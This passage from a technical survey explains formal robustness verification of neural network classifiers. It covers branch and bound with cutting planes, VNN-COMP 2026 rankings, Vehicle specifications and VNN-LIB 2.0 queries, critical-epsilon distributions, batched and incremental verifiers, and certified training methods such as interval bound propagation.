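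The multipliers also let the tool rule out impossible cases. Suppose another neuron has the weighted sum −x₁ − x₂ − 0.1. It can't be active at the same time as the first neuron, because the two sums add up to −0.1 and so can't both be positive. If branch and bound creates a case where both are active, subtracting β times each sum from the margin adds 0.1β to the margin's lower bound. A large enough β pushes the bound above zero, and the tool closes the case. Plain CROWN might leave the case open even after every neuron had been split, so Wang and colleagues point out that CROWN with branch and bound is not complete on its own, and they prove that their version is complete.

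### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that every real input satisfies but that rules out some of the values the relaxation allows. In the two-neuron example, adding the cutting plane h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2ε to the relaxation would give the exact margin without any splits. Such constraints are hard to find for a large network.

One of the methods in alpha-beta-CROWN, called BICCOS, infers them from the branch-and-bound search. Suppose the search has proved the case in which neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 5 is active. No counterexample can then combine those two states. In the mixed-integer encoding, where b is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, this becomes

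b₁ + (1 − b₅) ≥ 1.

The constraint applies to every other part of the search tree, so a single proof can help to close many other cases.

### Why graphics processors help

Graphics processors are fast at bound propagation because it consists largely of matrix multiplications, and they can handle many cases at once. Linear programming solvers are hard to run this way. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 queries about a small network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Each query had a one-hour limit. An older verifier based on linear programming averaged 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36% of the queries. Beta-CROWN averaged 208,018 branches in 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%. The older verifier's figures come from its developers, so some of the gap may be due to different hardware.

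How much the full method improves on CROWN alone depends on the network. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.3, CROWN alone proved robustness for 1.0% of 200 test images, and the full method proved it for 70.5%. PGD gave an upper bound of 76.5%. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, CROWN alone reached 24.1%, and the full method reached 24.8%, which equaled the upper bound from PGD.

### The rules and entrants of VNN-COMP 2026

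An instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. For example, a robustness instance might consist of an MNIST classifier, one image, a value of ε and a limit of a few minutes. A benchmark is a set of related instances. Ladner and colleagues state that the time limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours, although a few of the 2026 benchmarks exceed this. All verifiers run on rented machines of equal cost, and ten of the 13 entrants in 2026 chose a machine with a GPU.

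A verifier gets 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scores 100, which gives a benchmark of 18 instances the same weight as one of 1,080. Speed does not affect the score as long as the verifier answers in time. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

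The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total, and a perfect score was 2,400. In the table, incorrect results include reported violations without a valid counterexample.

| Place | Verifier | Score | Instances solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
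| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and also won the smaller second track. Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, solved 92%. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines several established techniques, including optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

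Penalties changed the order further down the ranking. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, would have finished third without its 94 incorrect results, 86 of them on one benchmark of sentence classifiers. A late bug in Agate made its counterexamples invalid, which explains much of its poor result.

SuperSimple is a verifier that does not use branch and bound. It runs PGD, then plain CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and reports "unknown" if all three fail. It still solved 46% of the instances on a machine without a graphics processor. It solved 149 of 150 instances in a benchmark of malware classifiers, so that benchmark is no longer very useful for evaluating more elaborate verifiers.

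### Results on image classifiers

Seven of the benchmarks test the robustness of image classifiers to changes in the input pixels. The table shows how many instances alpha-beta-CROWN proved, refuted and left undecided in each year. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Benchmark | Networks and number of parameters | 2025: proved / refuted / undecided | 2026: proved / refuted / undecided |
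|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 residual networks, 2.5–3.8 million | 100 / 29 / 71 | 127 / 33 / 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 1 residual network, 3.6 million | 137 / 38 / 25 | 139 / 38 / 23 |
| Vision transformers | 2 small transformers, 68,000–76,000 | 125 / 0 / 75 | 123 / 0 / 77 |
| CORA | 9 fully connected networks, 0.6–1.1 million | 22 / 131 / 27 | 25 / 127 / 28 |
| VGG16 | 1 convolutional network, 138 million | 17 / 1 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 0 |
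| Traffic signs | 3 binarised networks, 0.9–1.8 million | 0 / 43 / 2 | 0 / 36 / 9 |
| Certified training | 6 convolutional networks | not held | 27 / 11 / 22 |

The clearest progress was on CIFAR-100, where the number of undecided instances fell from 71 to 40. Results on most other benchmarks barely changed. A difference of two or three instances means little because the instances are not identical from year to year. For example, one VGG16 property was false in 2025 and none was in 2026.

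These figures are not certified accuracy. The alpha-beta-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, removed images that CROWN alone could verify easily. For the transformers, the team also removed every image for which PGD found a counterexample. The remaining images are harder than a random sample, so a verifier may prove a much smaller share of them robust than of the whole test set.

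A verifier that reports more proofs is not always better. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, far more than any other entrant. Nobody found a counterexample, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because its creators removed most of the false properties. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. In 2025 NNV reported 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, while alpha-beta-CROWN found 29 counterexamples. These total 219, so the two verifiers must have contradicted each other on at least 19 instances. NNV's entry included a method that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

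### What remains out of reach

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how difficult a network is to verify. VGG16 has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 inputs, yet alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties let only a single pixel change, which leaves most neurons decided, while others let every pixel change. Another benchmark has networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. These networks generate an image of a vehicle and estimate its distance, and alpha-beta-CROWN solved 20 of 21 instances.

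The radius matters as much as the network. The MetaRoom benchmark tests classifiers of indoor objects, with up to 7.4 million parameters, against small camera movements. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 99 of 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The pixel radii in the other image benchmarks are also small, for example ε = 1/255 for the transformers, which is a single step of brightness.

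Larger radii don't always take longer to verify, because training affects the result too. The certified training benchmark uses convolutional networks whose training was designed to make verification easier. Before the competition, its author ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Proved robust | Timed out |
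|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust. If every image that timed out is robust, true robust accuracy is 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one. The competition used 60 of these images, including 18 that had timed out at 1,000 seconds, and allowed an average of six minutes for each. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38 of them, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

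Timeouts also limit methods that rely on a verifier. De Palma and colleagues asked which pixels could change by up to 0.25 without affecting the label given by an MNIST classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs. The standard method treats a pixel as important whenever the verifier times out, and it marked so much of the image as important that the result explained little. Their alternative lists the pixels with a known counterexample separately from the undecided ones.

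Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are even harder to verify. The two in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the larger CIFAR-100 network, yet alpha-beta-CROWN left 77 of 200 instances undecided. Splitting a ReLU into two cases makes it exactly linear in each case, but transformers also contain smooth functions such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Splitting the range of a smooth function reduces the error of the linear bounds but doesn't eliminate it. The benchmark's transformers had already been simplified to make the task easier, with only two or three layers and batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation.

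No verifier has yet proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. Most of the networks' weights are restricted to −1 and 1, and they use a sign function, which jumps from one value to the other. The radii range from 1 to 15, apparently in steps of pixel brightness. The lack of proofs may be due more to the networks than to the verifiers, because alpha-beta-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45 properties in 2026, leaving at most nine that could be true.

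## A digit-recognition specification with epsilon and a dataset

A robustness instance in the verification competition contains one image and one radius, written as fixed numbers. Measuring how robust a digit classifier is takes hundreds of images and several radii, and therefore thousands of queries. The MNIST specification in Vehicle's tutorial states the property once for all of them, and the user supplies the network, the radius and the images when compiling it.

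*The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2023) describes how one specification compiles to verifier queries, a loss function for training, and code for Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends this to three more proof checkers, for proofs about whole systems that contain a network. The digit example needs only the verifier queries.

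### The declarations

The specification begins by naming the things it refers to. A tensor is an array of numbers.

| Declaration | Annotation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `Image = Tensor Real [28, 28]` | none | an image is a 28-by-28 array of real numbers |
| `Label = Index 10` | none | a label is a whole number from 0 to 9 |
| `classifier : Image -> Tensor Real [10]` | `@network` | the network turns an image into ten scores |
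| `epsilon : Real` | `@parameter` | the radius is a real number |
| `n : Nat` | `@parameter(infer=True)` | the number of images is a whole number |
| `trainingImages : Vector Image n` | `@dataset` | there is a list of n images |
| `trainingLabels : Vector Label n` | `@dataset` | there is a list of n labels |

Each annotation marks where a file or value comes from outside the specification. The network declaration gives only a type, and Vehicle attaches an actual network later, so the same specification works for any classifier that takes a 28-by-28 image and returns ten scores. The radius also has no value until the user compiles the specification with an option such as `--parameter epsilon:0.005`. The user can try another radius by changing that number, without editing the specification.

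The compiler infers n from the data files, so the user can add images without editing the specification. Because both lists have length n, the declarations also require one label per image. For example, 500 images with 499 labels do not fit the specification.

Four definitions then build up the property:

- `validImage` requires every pixel to lie between 0 and 1.
- `advises` states that the network gives an image a certain label if that label's score is strictly higher than every other score.
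- `boundedByEpsilon` requires every entry of a perturbation to lie between −ε and ε.
- `robustAround` takes an image and a label. It requires the network to advise that label for every valid image that results from subtracting a bounded perturbation.

`boundedByEpsilon` describes the L-infinity ball without computing a norm, since the largest change is at most ε exactly when every change is at most ε. Subtracting the perturbation instead of adding it makes no difference, because the limits are symmetric.

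The inequality in `advises` is strict, so a tie counts as a failure. The label comes from the dataset, so the property is classification robustness. The share of test images that pass is the certified accuracy.

### One verdict per image

The last declaration applies `robustAround` to each image and its label:

`robust = foreach i . robustAround (trainingImages ! i) (trainingLabels ! i)`

The exclamation mark picks out one item from a list. `foreach` produces a list of n truth values, and Vehicle reports each one separately. `forall` would instead produce a single truth value for the whole dataset. Vehicle expands a `forall` over a list into a conjunction, "the first image is robust and the second image is robust" and so on, which is false if any part is false.

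Suppose the network is robust at 499 of 500 images. The `forall` version returns "false", as it would if the network were robust at none of them. The `foreach` version returns 499 positive verdicts and identifies the image that failed. Vehicle's *Properties* manual page introduces `foreach` for this reason.

`robustAround` still needs `forall` because it covers infinitely many perturbations. No compiler can expand these into a list, so the verifier must handle this part of the property.

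Lists of properties work with verifiers and theorem provers, but Vehicle's manual says that the training output does not yet support them.

### From one image to nine queries

Take an image of a 7 and a radius of 0.005. The compiler turns the property into verifier queries in three steps:

1. Negate the property. The negation states that some bounded perturbation gives a valid image for which the network does not advise "7".
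2. Split the negation by rival digit. If the network does not advise "7", then at least one of the other nine digits scores as high as "7" or higher. Each rival gives one query.
3. Replace the perturbation with the altered image. A pixel of brightness 0.300 may then range from 0.295 to 0.305, and a black pixel from 0 to 0.005.

The query for the digit 9 consists of a range for each of the 784 pixels and the condition that the score for "9" is at least the score for "7". The other eight queries use the same ranges, but each replaces "9" with a different digit.

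According to *Vehicle* (2024), the compiler produces a tree that records how to combine the verifier's answers. Its leaves are queries, and its other nodes are "and" or "or". For the image of the 7, the tree has a single "and" node with nine leaves. The network is robust at this image if no query has a solution. If one query has a solution, that solution is a counterexample, whatever the other eight answers are. If the verifier proves that eight queries have no solution but times out on the ninth, robustness at this image remains undecided.

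The tutorial runs the specification on two images at ε = 0.005 with the verifier Marabou. Vehicle reports all nine queries complete for each image and verifies both. With 500 images, the same command would produce 500 trees of nine queries each, or 4,500 queries in total.

Some valid Vehicle specifications have no equivalent set of queries. *Vehicle* gives two causes of compiler errors: non-linear constraints, and quantifiers that alternate between "for every" and "there is". An L2 ball constraint is non-linear because it contains a sum of 784 squares. The statement "there is a positive radius at which every perturbation is harmless" alternates quantifiers, so a user cannot ask directly for an image's critical epsilon and has to try one radius after another.

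### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Vehicle can write its queries in VNN-LIB, the file format that most verifiers read. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) found that the first version of the format had no formal grammar, so verifiers had implemented incompatible variants of it. That version also had no precise definition of what a query means, which made it impossible to prove that a tool like Vehicle generates the right query.

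In the new version, the query about the digits 7 and 9 looks like this, after a line with the version number:

```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input X real [28,28])
  (declare-output Y real [10]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.005))
...
(assert (<= Y[7] Y[9]))
```

The dots stand for the limits on the other 783 pixels. The formal semantics turns such a file into the mathematical question of whether some input makes every assertion true. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda to check that its parts are consistent.

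The semantics does not define what the network computes, because the network is in a separate ONNX file and ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues dealt with this by listing the information VNN-LIB needs about a network format and leaving it unspecified. The reliability of a proof about a query therefore depends on the account of ONNX that supplies this information.

The word `real` in the example is a number type. Networks run on floating-point numbers, which are rounded, while many verifiers calculate as if the numbers were exact. If the scores for "7" and "9" are nearly equal, rounding can change which is higher. Version 1.0 gave users no way to say which arithmetic they meant. In version 2.0, users can choose `float32` to ask about the network with 32-bit rounding. If they choose `real`, they let the verifier ignore rounding and accept that a proof may not hold for the network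 as it runs.

A query can now also refer to several networks. The general form of standard robustness needs this because it compares the output at x′ with the output at x. Vehicle's tutorial warns that Marabou allows a network to occur only once in a specification. Until now, users worked around such limits by merging two copies of the network into one ONNX file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed.

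Version 2.0 lets a specification declare a second network as `equal-to` the first. The `isomorphic-to` keyword is for networks with the same structure and different weights, such as a classifier before and after retraining. A query could then check whether the two ever disagree within a ball. Both keywords indicate that the verifier can transfer bounds from one network to the other. Roy and colleagues expect large savings from this but give no measurements.

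The format still has no datasets or adjustable radius, so each combination of image and radius needs its own file. One file can cover all nine other digits because the format supports "or". Languages like Vehicle generate these files.

### From success rates to critical epsilons

In one of the tutorial's exercises, the reader runs the specification on, for example, 500 images at several radii and records the success rate at each. The rate should fall from 100% at the smallest radius to 0% at the largest. With five radii, this takes up to 22,500 queries.

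As with the ACAS Xu points, many of the checks are unnecessary, because testing three well-chosen radii per image is enough to fill in five columns. If the verifier finds at ε = 0.05 that only "9" can overtake "7", it can also skip the other eight digits at smaller radii, since they cannot overtake "7" there either.

A list of critical epsilons contains the whole table. Suppose five images have critical epsilons of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.11. The success rate at any radius is then the share of images whose critical epsilon is larger:

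| ε | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

Binary search finds these values one image at a time. If an image's critical epsilon is 0.034 and the search covers radii from 0 to 0.4, it proceeds like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.03125 |
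| Verdict | refuted | refuted | refuted | proved | refuted | proved |

After six steps, the critical epsilon must lie between 0.03125 and 0.0375. Since epsilon is a parameter, a short script can run the search by changing one number in the command.

Timeouts slow the search. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399. Eight queries per image would have been enough if no query had timed out, but the average was 12.7. They therefore ran several queries at once. A proof of robustness at one radius lets the search cancel queries at smaller radii, and a counterexample lets it cancel queries at larger radii.

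An image took 2.7 hours on average with one query running at a time. Running eight at a time cut this to 1.2 hours but raised the total processor time from 2.8 hours to 7.6. Running sixteen at a time was slower than running eight because each query had less memory.

### How critical epsilons are distributed

Bosman and colleagues used this search on 12 fully connected MNIST networks that other researchers had trained without special measures for robustness. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, left out any that the network misclassified, and limited each query to an hour.

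On the training images, the average critical epsilon ranged from 0.030 for the least robust network to 0.073 for the most robust, relu_4_1024. The most fragile images had critical epsilons far below these averages. For relu_4_1024, one image had a critical epsilon of only about 0.005.

A single radius can therefore rank networks misleadingly. The table shows the share of correctly classified training images at which two of the networks were robust:

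| Network | ε = 0.012 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| net | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% |

Someone who tested only at 0.012, a common choice in the literature, would prefer the network that does worse at 0.04.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical epsilons were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most images then have fairly small values and a few have much larger ones. Researchers could use such a fit to estimate the success rate at untested radii. For example, one network's critical epsilons had a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation puts about 83% of images above 0.04 and 18% above 0.1.

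The evidence for a log-normal distribution is limited. The statistical test could reject this distribution but not confirm it, and with at most 100 images per network it may have been too weak to reject it. When Bosman and colleagues repeated the analysis for five of the networks with 400 other images, the test no longer supported a log-normal fit. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples of values on a grid. The larger sample may also have revealed a real departure from the log-normal shape.

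The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly, so a network was about as robust on new images as on its training images. Which images were fragile depended partly on the network. The rank correlation between two networks' critical epsilons averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 means that both networks rank the images identically.

### What timeouts do to the distributions

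Bosman and colleagues also studied CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, using alpha-beta-CROWN and again allowing an hour per query. If no query times out or returns an error, the lower and upper bounds on an image's critical epsilon differ by one grid step, which was 0.002 for MNIST and about 0.004 for the other datasets.

The table gives results for test images on three fully connected networks, each trained once in the standard way and once on images altered by PGD. An image counts as "undecided near the threshold" if at least one query between its two bounds failed, and as "unsolved" if every query failed.

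| Network | Training | Average lower bound | Average gap | Undecided near the threshold | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | standard | 0.073 | 0.003 | 19% | 0% |
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | PGD | 0.290 | 0.003 | 31% | 0% |
| GTSRB, 7 × 1024 | standard | 0.007 | 0.010 | 63% | 0% |
| GTSRB, 7 × 1024 | PGD | 0.015 | 0.029 | 85% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1024 | standard | 0.002 | 0.008 | 44% | 30% |
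| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1024 | PGD | 0.006 | 0.023 | 30% | 62% |

The gaps are small compared with the critical epsilons for MNIST, so those distributions are reliable, but for the traffic signs the gaps are larger than the critical epsilons. The true average for the traffic signs is between 0.007 and 0.017 after standard training, and between 0.015 and 0.044 after PGD training. These ranges overlap slightly, so the averages alone don't prove that PGD training made the network more robust. The CIFAR-10 results were so incomplete that Bosman and colleagues left them out of their further analysis.

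Binary search converges on the critical epsilon, where failures cluster because queries are hardest. Simple bounds are often enough for a proof well below that value, and counterexamples are easy to find well above it.

More time might not have helped much with CIFAR-10, where 871 queries timed out and 103,369 ended in an error across all the networks in the study. Each graphics card had only 11 gigabytes of memory, which may have caused many of the errors, so newer hardware could narrow the gaps.

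### Verifying similar balls together

The MNIST searches alone took more than 8,000 hours of processor time, even though the networks were small. Most verifiers start each query from scratch, although the queries for one table concern the same network and many of the images are similar.

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) introduces BaVerLy, a verifier that handles several images at once for a fixed ε. Verifying one large box drawn around several balls fails because even similar digits are far apart as lists of pixels. The two closest images in the MNIST test set differ by 0.33 in the L-infinity norm, roughly ten times a typical radius. A box that covers both balls also contains a vast number of other images, and the network probably mislabels some of them.

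Images of the same digit become more alike as they pass through the network, so BaVerLy merges them later:

1. It runs each image through the network and records which neurons are active.
2. It groups images that have the same label and similar patterns of active neurons, usually in batches of at most four or eight.
3. It computes bounds for each ball separately up to a chosen layer.
4. From that layer on, it makes a single query for the batch. The query allows the layer's values to come from any one of the balls, but not from the space between them.
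5. If the query has no solution, the network is robust in every ball of the batch. Otherwise, the solution points to one suspect ball. BaVerLy checks that ball on its own and continues with the rest.

Larger batches require fewer queries but make each one harder. BaVerLy tries several batch sizes and increasingly favours those that have worked best.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared it with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier it is built on. Both verifiers are complete, and they proved the same balls robust. The table shows the results for the first 100 test images of each dataset. The second column gives the number of images proved robust out of those correctly classified.

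| Network and radius | Proved robust | MIPVerify, one by one | BaVerLy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvMed, 0.03 | 98 of 100 | 32.0 hours | 12.0 hours | 2.6 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, 0.1 | 69 of 88 | 27.9 hours | 19.3 hours | 1.4 |
| MNIST, 5 × 100, 0.03 | 84 of 92 | 11.7 hours | 4.9 hours | 2.4 |
| MNIST, 6 × 100, 0.03 | 80 of 92 | 18.9 hours | 11.8 hours | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMed, 0.001 | 49 of 50 | 4.0 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.6 |

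The first 100 images include only about ten of each class, so there are few similar images to group. When all 100 images showed the same class, the average speed-up was 2.3 and the highest was 4.1, for the digit 1. The lowest speed-ups came from sets in which more images failed, where BaVerLy has to break up more batches. For the digit 3, at least half of the balls it singled out were not robust.

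These figures do not measure how BaVerLy compares with the fastest verifiers. MIPVerify dates from 2019 and runs on CPUs, whereas alpha-beta-CROWN uses a GPU. The largest network in the comparison had about 7,000 ReLUs, and the CIFAR-10 radius was about a quarter of one brightness step.

### Reusing learned conflicts

The queries in a binary search are similar in a different way, because they concern one image at several radii. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, save work by reusing conflicts from earlier queries. A conflict is a combination of neuron states that no counterexample can have. BICCOS turns such conflicts into cutting planes, but uses them within a single query.

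A conflict at one radius remains valid at every smaller radius, but not at a larger one, where the ball contains new inputs.

In the binary search above, the query at 0.1 can reuse conflicts from 0.2, even though the verifier refuted robustness at 0.2. It may have ruled out many combinations before it found the counterexample. The query at 0.0375 can reuse conflicts from 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, but not from 0.025.

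Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou. At each step of the search, a separate solver for true-or-false constraints compares the current combination of neuron states with the stored conflicts. If the combination contains a known conflict, Marabou abandons that branch. If the combination contains all but one of the states in a conflict, the remaining neuron must be in the opposite state, so Marabou doesn't need to split on it.

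The method was tested by searching for the critical epsilon of each of 1,000 MNIST images, to within 0.001, on a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. It cut the average time per image from 315.6 seconds to 233.5, a speed-up of 1.35, and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185. More than 80% remained unsolved. Marabou stored an average of 107 conflicts per image, which led to only about eight abandoned branches or forced states.

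The method worked better when Marabou split the input region. Each part then lies inside the region it came from, so Marabou can reuse every conflict found there. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system, the average time fell from 84.1 seconds to 43.9. Binary search allows less reuse, because after each proof it moves to a larger radius, where the conflicts from that proof no longer apply.

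## Image classifiers trained to pass verification

Ordinary training does little to make a classifier robust at useful radii. *Property-Driven Training*, a chapter of the Vehicle language's tutorial, gives verification results for a small clothing-image classifier on 500 examples. As epsilon rises through four values, the share of examples proved robust falls from 82.6% to 29.8%, 3.8% and 0%. To improve robustness, researchers make epsilon part of training.

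The simplest way to train a classifier for robustness is to add randomly altered copies of each training image, drawn from its epsilon-ball and given the original's label. According to Vehicle, this can teach wrong labels, because the true boundary between two classes may run through a ball. If balls around images of different classes overlap, the new examples can contradict one another. Networks also rarely misclassify randomly chosen points, so the more effective methods estimate the point in each ball where the network performs worst.

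### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. With two classes it equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin of the correct class, so it is close to 0 for a large positive margin and grows as the margin becomes negative. Robust training minimises the worst loss in each ball instead:

minimise the average, over training images x with label y, of [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x′), y) ].

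Finding the exact maximum is as hard as verification, so training methods approximate it. Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulated in this way, runs PGD on each image and uses the loss at the point it finds, which is a lower bound on the true maximum.

Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss within the epsilon-ball. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) computed this bound from interval bounds on the class scores. Their method gives the correct class the lowest score that the bounds allow and every other class the highest, then calculates the cross-entropy of these scores. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, so it can be repeated at every training step.

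The two-neuron network from the explanation of bound propagation shows how the losses differ. Its correct class scores 1, and its rival scores ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With the centre at (0, 0) and ε = 0.3:

| Where the loss comes from | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The centre (ordinary training) | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| The worst point in the ball (adversarial training, if PGD finds it) | 0.4 | 0.51 |
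| Interval bounds (certified training) | −0.2 | 0.80 |

### Why networks that resist attack are hard to verify

The network in the example is robust at ε = 0.3, but interval bounds can't prove it. Suppose its rival class scored 2 · ReLU(x₁) instead. The worst margin would still be 0.4, so adversarial training would not favour either network. But interval bounds are exact for the new network, so its certified loss is 0.51 instead of 0.80, and certified training favours it.

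Gowal and colleagues found that large networks adapt in a similar way. Interval bounds are very loose for most networks but become tight during certified training. Adversarial training does not push networks toward tight bounds, so the bounds can loosen from layer to layer and leave many neurons undecided. A verifier may then have to split the query into more cases than it can check within the time limit.

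Some networks that resist attack are still not robust. Gowal and colleagues show an example in which PGD, run for 200 steps from each of ten starting points, found no misclassified image within ε = 0.1 of an image of an 8. An exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network labels "2".

### Mixing the two losses

Certified training on interval bounds alone reduces accuracy, because it rules out many networks that are robust but have loose bounds. Most recent methods therefore combine it with adversarial training. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses

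α · (certified loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss).

With α = 0.5, the example network has a loss of about 0.66. Another method, SABR, runs PGD and then computes interval bounds over a small box near the point PGD finds, instead of over the whole ball.

These mixed losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. This is acceptable because a verifier checks the network after training. In the best MTL-IBP settings that Kaulen and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, the weight on the certified loss, α, was only 0.001 to 0.002 at ε = 2/255 and between 0.2 and 0.5 at ε = 8/255.

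Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced AD-CERT in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They train a "teacher" network against PGD, then train a "student" network of the same design to give altered images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the originals. A second loss term tightens the student's interval bounds. The table compares teachers and students. "Resisted attack" is the share of test images on which AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, found no wrong label, and the last column is certified accuracy according to alpha-beta-CROWN.

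| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Resisted attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | teacher | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | student | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
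| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

For the students, the share of images that resisted attack is only slightly higher than the share proved robust, so few images remain undecided. For the teachers, the verifier settled almost no images. However, the figure of "about 0%" comes from only ten images per network, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds. If it could prove 20% of all images robust in that time, it would still fail on all ten about one time in nine.

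Some PGD-trained networks are easier to verify than the teachers. For Bosman and colleagues' PGD-trained, fully connected MNIST network, the verifier could closely determine most of the critical epsilons. The teachers are seven-layer convolutional networks, which are harder to verify.

Making the students provable lowers their clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST, but by 9.5 points on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and by almost 20 at 8/255. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, since the CIFAR-10 teacher for the larger radius is 15 points less accurate than the one for the smaller radius.

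### Current certified accuracies

The students' results are close to the best available. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 94.00% with carefully tuned interval training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard-width network from the competition's certified training benchmark reached 66.04%.

The highest figure Melis and colleagues list at 8/255 is 40.39%, for a network called SortNet. Its design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1, so its output can never change by more than its input does. This design works less well at 2/255, where SortNet reaches only 56.94%.

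Gowal and colleagues' 2018 networks had certified accuracies of 97.8% on MNIST at radius 0.1, 92.0% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. In the eight years since, the CIFAR-10 figure for ReLU networks has risen by less than four percentage points.

### Raising epsilon during training

Certified training usually starts below the full radius because interval bounds in an untrained network can grow so quickly from layer to layer that training becomes unstable. Gowal and colleagues start with ε = 0, where the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, then slowly raise ε while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one.

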